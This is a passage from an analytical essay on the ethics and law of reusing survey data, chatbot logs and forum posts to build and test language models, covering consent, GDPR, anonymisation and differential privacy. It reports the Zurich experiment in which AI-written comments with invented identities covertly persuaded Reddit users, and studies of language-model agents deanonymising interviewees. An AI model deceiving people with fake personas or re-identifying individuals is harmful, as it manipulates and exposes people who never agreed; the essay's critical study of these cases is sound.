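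Zhao and colleagues needed much less detail for their own experiment. They gave four language models a person's country, education and type of area (urban or rural), and asked them to predict that person's answers to 36 questions. They then compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the participants' answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.2 on 75% of the questions. Alpaca, a small open model, did so on 11.1%, and did worse overall than a method that spread its answers evenly over the options. These comparisons are all between groups, so Zhao and colleagues could have published the percentages for each group and let others repeat the test. Individual rows are useful for a different task, such as learning how religion, income and age combine to predict one person's views, which is also the task respondents have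 most reason to worry about.

Training does not always require individual responses either. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on group percentages, which brought predictions up to 46% closer to real answers than earlier methods had. The researchers needed Pew's individual responses to calculate the percentages, but people who download SubPOP do not. Percentages for a very small group can still reveal something about its members.

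A builder can also publish only a script, without any survey data. Each user gets the original file from the archive, accepts the archive's terms and runs the script to rebuild the dataset. This respects a ban on redistribution and lets the archive correct or withdraw a file, but the script may break whenever the archive changes its website or file format. Zhao and colleagues say that their data and code are in an online repository. Before copying it, a user should check whether it contains the participants' answers or only the means of rebuilding them, since a ban on redistribution would apply to the answers.

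For AlignSurvey, Lin and colleagues gathered more than 400,000 survey records and 44,000 interview dialogues, and released both the datasets and a family of models fine-tuned for the task. A condition such as "non-profit purposes only" can stay with a dataset if every user copies it into the documentation of any file they make from it. It is much less likely to stay with a model, which people download for what it can do and then adapt.

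None of this shows that any of these projects broke an archive's rules, since archives can give permission privately and papers often leave such arrangements out. But permission given to a dataset's builder may not cover the people who download it, so they should ask for that permission in writing or apply to the archive themselves.

### What the law says about secondary use

Under US law, whether researchers can reuse a survey depends little on what respondents were told. Section 46.104(d)(4) of the Common Rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information from the consent requirements if it meets one of four conditions. Two of these matter for surveys. One is that the identifiable information is publicly available. The other is that the researcher records the information so that nobody can readily work out who the respondents are, does not contact them and does not try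 to re-identify them. The remaining two conditions concern research under US health privacy rules and federal research using certain government records. A study can meet any of the four even if respondents would not have expected it.

A researcher who only downloads Ruth's coded file will probably not need the exemption, since Ruth is unlikely to count as that researcher's human subject. The exemption matters if the pollster lends the researcher a fuller file that includes Ruth's postcode and date of birth, and the researcher extracts only what the study needs. Many universities want their review office, not the researcher, to decide whether the exemption applies.

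Under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not then use it in a way incompatible with them. If the new use rests on neither consent nor a specific law, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to judge compatibility by considering the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people and the safeguards. A pollster that gave Dutch voters' named answers to an advertising firm would do badly on nearly all of these factors.

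The GDPR does not treat reusing data for scientific research or statistics as incompatible with the original purpose, as long as the researchers follow Article 89(1). That article requires safeguards, above all keeping the data to the minimum, and researchers must use data that no longer identifies people whenever that would serve the purpose. A team that trained on identifiable rows when group percentages would have worked equally well would struggle to meet this standard. Article 89(2) also lets EU or national law limit certain rights, such as the right to see one's data or object to its use, where exercising them would seriously impair the research. The compatibility rule covers only the change of purpose, so using data on political or religious opinions still requires a separate exception.

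How much AI development counts as scientific research is disputed. The GDPR's preamble defines research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a narrower view in a preliminary opinion of January 2020. In its view, research follows recognised standards of method and ethics and aims to add to society's knowledge rather than mainly serve private interests. The Commission's 2025 reform proposal would add a definition that allows research to also pursue a commercial interest. A published study of how well chatbots reflect European opinion would count as research under all three views. A company that trains its product on the same survey responses and publishes nothing would have a weak claim to be doing research under the Supervisor's view.

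The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it does not cover a downloaded survey file that is fully anonymous. The World Values Survey says its users receive only anonymous data, and it makes each national team responsible for checking this before depositing its file. If the checks failed for even a few participants, the GDPR applies to those participants' rows, and a researcher who assumed the file was anonymous may not have prepared a lawful basis for processing them.

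### Whether respondents agreed in any meaningful sense

Defenders of reuse can point out that respondents agreed to research in general. Nobody running a poll in 2017 could have listed the studies of 2026, and requiring fresh consent for each one would end most secondary research, including work respondents would welcome. The answers are de-identified, the risk to any one person is small, and the privacy statement covered public release. This argument is convincing for tests of existing models, because comparing a chatbot's answers with Pew's percentages is very close to what political scientists have always done with polls.

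Consent becomes a weaker justification for reuse as the use moves away from what people had in mind, even if the written consent was broad. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood samples to researchers from Arizona State University. The consent form referred to studying the causes of behavioural and medical disorders, but the members understood that the research was about diabetes, which was widespread among them. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and some of the findings contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university paid $700,000 in a settlement in 2010 and returned the samples. Survey answers are less intimate and less sacred than blood, but the case shows that people can have a serious complaint about how others use their contribution even when no one has exposed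 them individually.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004 and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains this kind of complaint. On her account, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a new use violates their privacy if it breaks those norms, whether or not the information was secret. Applying the theory means comparing the old and new flows of information by subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the conditions under which it is shared.

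Ruth and the information she gave stay the same, but the recipients change from people who study or read about public opinion to people who build chatbots. The conditions change too if her answer goes from describing what Americans think to shaping what a program writes. Nissenbaum treats such a change as suspect but not automatically wrong, because a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the aims of the original setting at least as well as the old one.

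This makes the theory more useful than a simple appeal to what respondents expected. Pew invites people to join the panel so that policy makers, business leaders, journalists and other citizens will hear their opinions. A test showing that a popular chatbot represents older widows' opinions poorly serves that aim. SubPOP is a harder case. Suh and colleagues want their models to help pollsters try out questions and decide which groups to sample more heavily, and they say explicitly that the models should not replace human participants. Used this way, the models could improve polls. But a client with a small budget might well skip the poll and use the model instead, and then Ruth's answers would have helped build a model that makes anyone less likely to survey her again.

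Commercial use raises a different objection. Pew's members could expect companies to read the results, since companies have long read polls and Pew names business leaders among its audience. They had less reason to expect a company to make their answers part of a product. Members accept a small payment for something that Pew presents largely as a way of being heard, and the phrase "research-related purposes" does not suggest product development. A company that wants to train a model on the panel's answers should therefore get Pew's agreement, even if it finds no clause forbidding the use, and Pew should tell its members before agreeing.

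The number of members who would object is unknown, but Pew could ask them how they feel about AI developers using their answers. It has already surveyed the panel about artificial intelligence several times since 2021, and in May 2023 it ran a wave on "Americans and their data".

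## Using chat logs and forum posts

Pew's panel members knew they were taking part in a survey, even if nobody told them about language models. People who use a chatbot or post on a forum are there for other reasons, such as getting help with a cover letter or advice about a relative. Researchers who want to use their text can ask permission before they start typing, rely on a website's terms of use, or collect what they have already shared.

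### Three routes to a chat log

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked users for consent before collecting the conversations in *WildChat*. They offered two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that anyone could use without an account. Visitors first had to accept terms covering the collection, use and sharing of their data. A pop-up then asked them to agree that their data "may be published or shared". Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gathered just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

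The first screen listed product development as well as research, so it disclosed commercial use more clearly than PRISM's consent form did. It is less clear how freely users agreed. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which analyses the same logs, suggests that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT. About a quarter of the IP addresses were in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer its service, so for many people there, refusing the terms meant going without GPT-4.

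*Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in the logs, warns that free, anonymous access may also have encouraged sensitive or forbidden uses. Two automatic filters between them flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic, most of them sexual. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that the creators had to remove more information after other researchers alerted them.

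The published files also contain a scrambled version of each IP address, which can be used to link conversations by the same person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, links conversations this way in a later release. Someone who agreed to have their chats published may not have realised that strangers could read them as a series.

For *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran a website where people could try 25 language models for free if they accepted terms of use that allowed the researchers to release their conversations. The dataset contains a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses. WildChat also required users to accept terms, but its pop-up was only about publication. The difference matters because hardly anyone reads terms. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had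 543 students sign up for an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause demanding their first-born child as payment.

Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained identifying details, but otherwise released the raw text, including 54,427 conversations that a filter had flagged as potentially harmful. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), which reuses the data, the dataset's licence allows commercial use but forbids sharing copies or trying to identify anyone. The users' privacy therefore depends on downloaders keeping their promise to follow these terms.

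ShareGPT was a browser extension that let users share a ChatGPT conversation through a web link. Other people collected the conversations, and developers trained Vicuna and many other models on them. Researchers disagree about whether users had consented. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) treats using the extension as willing consent to collection and sharing. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) points out that users may not have expected the site to show their chats to the public. That study started with 50,496 chats and, after filtering, still had about 30,000 that contained identifying information.

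The more convincing view is that sharing a link to a chat does not make the chat fair to collect. Most people who send a link have a particular reader in mind, even if anyone could open it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, because people were exposing chats by accident. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of shared links, has ethics approval, redacts personal details and bans commercial use, but it still treats shared chats as fair to collect.

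WildChat has the best claim to consent of the three, but other projects ask for consent more carefully. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that people install to donate their chats to an open dataset. The extension waits before uploading chats, and its developers remove them on request but warn that someone may already have a copy. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers paid 300 people up to $12 each for their ChatGPT histories and other files, with explicit consent. They share the data with nobody and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. This protects the donors well but prevents other teams from checking the results.

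None of these projects obtains consent from the other people who appear in a chat. For example, when a user pastes in a sister's angry email and asks for help with a reply, the sister has not consented to the use of her email.

### What chatbot companies do by default

The companies that run chatbots hold far more conversations than any public dataset. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people with a free or paid personal account for its chatbot Claude choose whether the company may train on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they couldn't continue using Claude until they did. The updated terms cover only new and resumed chats. If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days, though it won't use deleted conversations in future training. Customers on its commercial terms,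 including schools, governments and developers, are exempt.

Users can choose whether Anthropic trains on their chats, as the company says, but the default is now to allow it. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, and now does so unless they turn it off. In the pop-up that existing users saw, the switch was already on. A pre-set switch does not count as consent under the GDPR, so in Europe a company with such a default needs another legal ground.

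Anthropic was following its competitors. Since 2023 OpenAI has let people with personal ChatGPT accounts turn off training on their chats, but has left it on by default. In 2025 Google's Gemini app also used adults' chats for training unless they changed a setting, and Google warned that human reviewers read some of them. All three companies exempted business customers from this default, so individual users, who had the least bargaining power, were the ones who had to opt out.

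Chatbots can now also connect to other services. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes Claude carrying out longer tasks and working with connected apps. In its *statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports that several unnamed companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI tools could access. The regulator told them that this would break the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. One of its concerns was that people who write to a user are unlikely to know that an AI agent has access to their messages. People whose emails a user pastes into an ordinary chat are just as unlikely to know that the chatbot has them.

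### How "Am I the Asshole" became moral training data

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Readers reply with a verdict, such as "NTA" for "not the asshole". The forum gives researchers who want to teach or test moral judgement a large supply of everyday dilemmas that people have already judged.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,000 of these stories, with 625,000 verdicts from commenters. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes et al., 2020) includes situations from the same forum, along with the social rules that paid workers wrote for them. One part of *ETHICS* (Hendrycks et al., 2020), a test of models' moral knowledge, uses longer posts, but only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, which excludes most of the difficult cases. The Allen Institute for AI then trained a model called Delphi on material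 from all three datasets and other sources. It opened Delphi to the public in 2021 to give verdicts on whatever people described, so one person's post could affect the verdict on someone else's situation.

The posters knew that strangers would read and judge them, and many used throwaway accounts for that reason. Nobody told them that their quarrels would become training data, and before 2020 few would have guessed. Deleting a post does not fully withdraw it, because the forum's software copies the text into a comment and datasets keep their own copies. The other people in the stories are worse off, because they may not know that the posts exist, as with a mother-in-law whose drinking is the subject of one.

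Recruited raters get much better treatment than the forum's posters. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study based on the forum, researchers at the Australian National University gave participants an information sheet, obtained their consent and paid them £1.95 for about 14 minutes. The people who wrote the original stories in these datasets received no information sheet and no money. This difference follows the American definition of a human subject, which usually excludes people whose public posts are studied. *Value Portrait* lists *Scruples* as available under the MIT licence, a standard permission for software, but a licence from the compilers cannot replace the posters' consent.

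### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on r/changemyview that posted AI-written arguments without disclosing that AI wrote them. They wanted to know how persuasive language models would be on the forum, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* and described how the system worked. Models wrote replies that were generic, tailored to the poster, or in the style of comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, used a language model to choose the best and published it after a random delay. To tailor replies, another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, according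 to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

The accounts also used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found a claimed identity in 42.9% of the comments. One planned prompt, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, prohibited deception about facts but allowed the model to make up a persona and a past. Another instruction to the models, according to iAfrica, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

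The researchers did not ask for consent because they thought that disclosure would make the study impossible. They reviewed every comment for harm before posting it, and argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. Their draft reported that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people, measured by how often users awarded a "delta" to mark a changed view. But a delta records what someone concedes in a thread, and is weak evidence of what they believe a month later.

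The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. In a reply quoted by Retraction Watch, the university called the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The ethics committee had told the team beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but a spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

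The researchers then decided not to publish. The university told Research Live that they made this decision "of their own accord" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. A data protection official also told SWI swissinfo.ch that profiling users might have broken the law.

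The study's importance doesn't justify its lack of consent. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the study plainly unethical, though they defend experiments on platforms in general. The researchers could have recruited people who agreed to debate an unidentified opponent that might be a machine. This would have been less natural, but participants would have known they were in an experiment. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented.

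### The EU's legitimate-interest test

Companies that train on European posts or chats without consent usually rely on legitimate interest. Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) explains how regulators should apply this ground to AI. An organisation must pass all three steps of the legitimate interest test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final in November, add that the organisation should do this assessment before it starts processing the data and keep a record of it.

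Suppose a company in Lyon wants to fine-tune a chatbot on 50,000 threads from a public forum about relationships.

1. **A legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example, so the company should pass if it says exactly what it is building.

2. **Necessity.** Using the posts must serve that interest, and no less intrusive method may be reasonably available that works just as well. The company has to consider whether 5,000 threads would be enough, or whether it could use invented quarrels. If it could achieve its aim without personal data, it fails here.

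3. **Balancing.** The posters' interests and rights must not override the company's. This depends on how sensitive the data are, how many people they concern, what could happen to them and what they could reasonably expect.

The third step is the hardest for the Lyon company. The posts are public, which helps, but the posters have no relationship with the company and wrote about intimate matters. Mentioning a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people expect it. The company can improve its position with safeguards that the law doesn't already require, such as a delay before training during which people can opt out without giving a reason. The EDPB also suggests excluding sites whose subject makes scraping them particularly intrusive, which might well rule out this forum.

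Even if the company passes, people keep the right to object. To use posts about health, sexuality or religion, the company also needs an exception to the ban on processing such data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that covers only private organisations, in some cases allows sensitive data that a company collects incidentally while taking measures to keep it out. A company that seeks out posts about relationship problems can hardly call the sensitive data in them incidental. If training was unlawful, a regulator can order the company to delete the dataset or, in some cases, the model.

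A consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the decision convincing. The court accepted Meta's interest in developing AI and did not require separate consent. It also took into account that Meta had told users about their right to object before training started.

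According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court found that users could expect AI training from June 2024, when Meta announced its plans. It could not establish that users expected this for older posts, but it let Meta use them because it judged that the company's interest outweighed the harm. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court treated sensitive data that users put in public posts about themselves as manifestly made public. That reasoning does not cover what they wrote about their relatives.

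The ruling followed only a preliminary examination and does not bind other courts. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application against Meta because it was not urgent, which left the main question open. Legislation may settle it. According to noyb, the text EU member states approved in October 2026 would presume that AI companies have an overriding interest, although people could still object. If noyb is right and the text becomes law, the balancing step would mostly favour the company before anyone had looked at the facts.

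### Whether public posts need consent

The case for using public posts without consent is strong for some research. The people who wrote the posts chose to publish them, and researchers cannot contact tens of thousands of people behind abandoned accounts. Requiring consent would limit the data to posts by people who answer researchers' messages. It would also make abuse and propaganda very hard to study, because the people who post them would refuse.

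People who post in public do not necessarily expect researchers to study their posts. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Most did not know that researchers used public tweets, and most thought that researchers should ask first. Their answers also depended on the study, and they were more comfortable with a computer analysing a tweet among thousands than with a researcher quoting it under their name. The survey is small, covers one platform and predates today's chatbots, so it can't show what Reddit users now think about AI training, but it does undermine the claim that posting in public amounts to agreeing to research.

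Not every use of public posts needs consent. Counting how often a forum's readers forgive a liar exposes nobody and is close to what any reader could do. Republishing whole stories is harder to justify, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the account that posted it. Training a model on a story adds the risk that the model repeats the text, and takes the story further from the audience its author chose. The fact that a conversation is public does not justify secretly intervening in it, as the Zurich team did.

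Researchers can also ask the community when they cannot ask each author. The moderators of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Moderators can't consent for their members, but they know what members would find intrusive. A team that publishes a dataset can release the posts' ID numbers instead of their text. Anyone who uses the dataset then has to download the posts again and gets only those still online. This respects people who have deleted their posts, but the dataset shrinks every year and nobody can reproduce the results exactly.

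## Anonymising the data and testing whether it worked

Researchers usually try to anonymise survey answers, ratings or chats before publishing them. If they succeed, the GDPR no longer applies to the data, and new uses at least don't reveal the identities of people who never agreed to them. Anonymising the data is difficult because the details that make a dataset useful also make the people in it recognisable.

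### Removing names and blurring details

The simplest method is to delete direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, or replace them with codes. Pew strips identifying details from its files, and PRISM uses coded IDs. Researchers lose little by this, since they rarely need the names, but someone who already knows a few facts about a person may still be able to identify them. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a file of hospital visits that contained no names. She matched his birth date, sex and postcode with the voter roll of the city where he lived.

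Less precise details can also single people out. Suppose a file covers 1,500 American adults and gives six details about each: age in six bands, gender in three categories, education in five, region in ten, religion in six and income in five. That makes 6 × 3 × 5 × 10 × 6 × 5 = 27,000 possible combinations, or 18 for every respondent. If every combination were equally common, each respondent would have about a 95% chance of being unique in the file. In reality some combinations are more common than others, but even if that made two respondents ten times as likely to match, more than half would still be unique.

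Someone who is unique in the file may not be unique in the country. The United States has about 260 million adults, so an average combination fits about 9,600 of them, and a stranger looking at Ruth's row can't tell which one she is. Her neighbour has a much better chance of identifying her row if Ruth has mentioned taking part, because the neighbour only has to search 1,500 rows. Unusual combinations also fit far fewer people than the average suggests. A rich Buddhist in her eighties in a thinly populated region might share hers with a few dozen others.

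Free text can make a person much easier to identify. If Ruth writes that she keeps bees, and one adult in a thousand does, the 9,600 candidates shrink to about ten. A second detail just as rare would probably leave only Ruth, unless the two tend to go together.

Coarsening makes details less precise, for example by turning a birth date into an age band or a town into a region. *K*-anonymity, which Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed in 1998, sets a target for how much to coarsen. A file is *k*-anonymous if every row has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 other rows. With *k* = 5, someone who knows all of Ruth's quasi-identifiers cannot narrow the search to fewer than five rows.

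Reaching that target with 1,500 people means losing a lot of detail. The researcher could keep three age bands, four regions, two levels of education and two of income, which makes 48 combinations with an average of 31 people each, and then delete or merge any group smaller than five. The file would no longer include gender or religion, so nobody could use it to study how religion affects people's ratings. The deletions would also mostly remove people with unusual combinations of traits, which is a poor result for a dataset meant to represent minorities.

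Even then, *k*-anonymity may not protect Ruth's opinion. If all five matching rows contain the same answer about guns, her neighbour learns what she thinks without knowing which row is hers. To prevent this, a later refinement called *ℓ*-diversity requires each group to contain several different answers.

The researcher must also decide in advance which columns an outsider could know, which is a harder problem. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how this can go wrong with film ratings that Netflix published in 2006. The ratings looked harmless, but eight of them with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even when two of the eight ratings were completely wrong. A long series of survey answers or chatbot ratings can also single out a person's record, and a conversation has no fixed columns to coarsen.

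### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, doesn't depend on guessing what an outsider knows. It is a property of the procedure that produces the published results. Let *D* be a dataset and *D*′ the same dataset without one person's record. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set of possible results *S*,

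Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

With *ε* = 0.1, Ruth's taking part can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With *ε* = 5, it could make some results 148 times as likely, so the phrase "differentially private" means little without the value of *ε*.

For a simple count, the publisher adds random noise whose typical size is proportional to 1/*ε*. Suppose 330 of the 1,500 respondents, or 22%, say that access to guns contributes "not too much" to gun violence. At *ε* = 0.5, the standard method adds or subtracts about three people, so the published figure might be 22.2%, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. In a group of twelve widows, the same noise could shift the count by three people, a quarter of the group.

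Each extra question also weakens the protection. Under the simplest rule, the *ε* values add up, so a publisher who wants a total of 1 across 500 questions can allow only 0.002 for each. The noise is then typically about 700 people, in a survey of 1,500. Better accounting methods reduce the noise a lot, but the method still works poorly for a small survey with hundreds of questions.

Developers can train models this way too, by limiting how much any one example can change the model and adding noise to each update. This usually makes the model less accurate, often most so for groups with little data. Developers also have to decide what to protect, such as each conversation or each participant. If a participant held six conversations and developers limit the influence of each one separately, the guarantee is much weaker for the participant than for a single conversation.

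Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If a survey finds that most older widows in rural areas oppose gun control, a neighbour can guess that Ruth, who is one of these widows, opposes it too. The neighbour could have made the same guess if Ruth had never answered the survey.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Researchers who publish conversations mostly rely on removing identifiers, because the other methods would destroy the text. A December 2025 release became a test of how well this works when anyone can use a language model to search the web.

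Anthropic (2025) redacted some details from 1,250 interviews about using AI at work before publishing them. It released the interviews to launch Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude interviews people for 10 to 15 minutes. The interviewees came from crowdwork platforms but had other main jobs. A thousand were from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science.

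Within a day, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University had told the company that she could link some of the scientists to their work. Li (2026) points out in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that the interviewer began by asking each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the initial idea to the final output. A full answer can be almost as revealing as the title of a paper. Follow-up questions drew out more details, which made some projects easy to recognise.

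Li used one language model to find 24 interviews that discussed published work. A second model searched the web for publications that matched each project and rated its confidence in each match. Matches for seven interviews got the highest rating. Li compared those transcripts with the publications herself and accepted six matches, which is 25% of the 24 interviews and 4.8% of the 125 scientists. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

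Linking an interview to a publication does not always identify the speaker, because a paper may have many authors. But some of the six had discussed a thesis or dissertation, which has only one author. Li rejected the seventh match because the project was probably still under review, though the search had found earlier papers, apparently by much the same team.

Li checked the matches against the publications but does not report confirming them with the interviewees. Some could be wrong, though the matches covered methods, results, timelines and the make-up of teams. The 25% figure is for scientists who discussed published work, so it is a poor guide to the risk for people in other jobs, such as lorry dispatchers. The eventual risk to the scientists may be higher than 4.8%, because more of their projects will become searchable as papers come out.

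Being identified could hurt these people, because some doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and others described uses of AI that their employers or journals might not allow.

Another project from 2026 suggests that the problem extends well beyond scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether models could match accounts belonging to the same person using only the accounts' text. One test linked users of the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and others linked separate sets of Reddit posts. In the best case, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. The researchers needed known answers to check the results against, so they used people whose accounts they could already connect,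 or split one person's posts in two. People who work hard to keep their identities apart may therefore be safer than these figures imply.

These results also matter for American research rules, which often depend on whether a researcher could "readily" ascertain someone's identity. It is hard to argue that an identification that takes four minutes and costs fifty cents falls outside that standard. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and cheap search agents are a good reason to do it sooner.

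### What the interviewees had agreed to

Anthropic says all the interviewees gave informed consent to research use and to the public release of their transcripts. Li objects that the company had not disclosed the full consent process, and that people may have thought the release would be anonymous. The script for interviews with the general workforce included the words "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Li does not show that the scientists heard these words, but an ordinary reader could easily take them to mean that strangers could not identify the speaker.

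Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, tell participants about the risk and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified in the dataset's description what participants had agreed to, but had done nothing more by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson added in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual, and that it follows strict de-identification procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

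This is a good answer to the charge of publishing without permission, but only a partial answer to Li, because people can agree to let strangers read their interviews without expecting to be identified. The advice to leave out identifying details was also hard to follow, since interviewees had to guess what a search agent could do with a description of their experiment while Claude was asking them to say more about it. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the consent form.

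Anthropic has since used the tool on a much larger scale, and reports that almost 81,000 people in 159 countries took part in one later study. It says it tells people how it plans to use their responses before they agree. For sessions that Claude users completed in December 2025, Anthropic's terms let it use the responses for research, improve its models with them and publish results. It may store the interviews for up to five years.

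The terms for sessions since 23 March 2026 are more explicit about sharing. Depending on what participants choose during the session, Anthropic may publish their de-identified responses or give their data to selected researchers and journalists. It may also combine a person's answers from several studies for analysis. Anthropic's supplementary policy lists model training among the possible uses. Letting people choose during the session is an improvement, particularly if they do so after answering the questions. Neither the terms nor the policy includes a warning that a reader might recognise someone from a de-identified response, although the session itself may include one.

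### When data counts as anonymous in EU law

Under EU law, the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, followed the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte, and the EDPS agreed.

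The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which ruled on 4 September 2025. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. An annotator's preference between two chatbot answers probably does too, so European researchers have less room to argue, as Americans do, over whether ratings are "about" the annotator.

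The court also held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If Deloitte had no realistic way to discover who wrote a comment, that comment could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal data for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on what the collector knows. The court sent the case back to the lower court. Under this ruling, a Dutch pollster would have to tell respondents that an AI laboratory will receive their coded answers, even if the laboratory could never identify them.

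The most detailed guide to applying the ruling is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In the EDPB's view, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but need not be zero. The assessment covers the intended recipients and anyone else who might realistically get hold of the data, such as hackers, so for a public file it covers everyone.

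Three criteria help to test a dataset:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record with information about the same person from elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual that depends on that person's data.

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. The file of 1,500 Americans fails the first, because most rows are unique. Its owner then has to examine whether someone could use those rows to identify people, because failing a test does not automatically make the data personal. The EDPB suggests that answers to an opinion survey may well pass the linkage test without traceable demographic details, but alignment researchers usually need those details to learn whose opinions a model reflects.

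The EDPB suggests testing an inference by comparing what someone could conclude from the published data with what they could conclude if one person's records, say Ruth's, had been left out from the start. If the conclusion about Ruth is the same both times, it comes from knowledge of people like her. This is close to the idea behind differential privacy, though the EDPB doesn't require a particular value of *ε*.

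Security can determine whether data count as anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, birth year and shortened postcode. Close friends who saw the table could recognise a patient if they knew the patient was in it. But the institute guards the table well, and nobody likely to obtain it would know whose records it contains, so the risk of linkage may be insignificant. It would be much harder to treat the same table as anonymous if it were on a public website.

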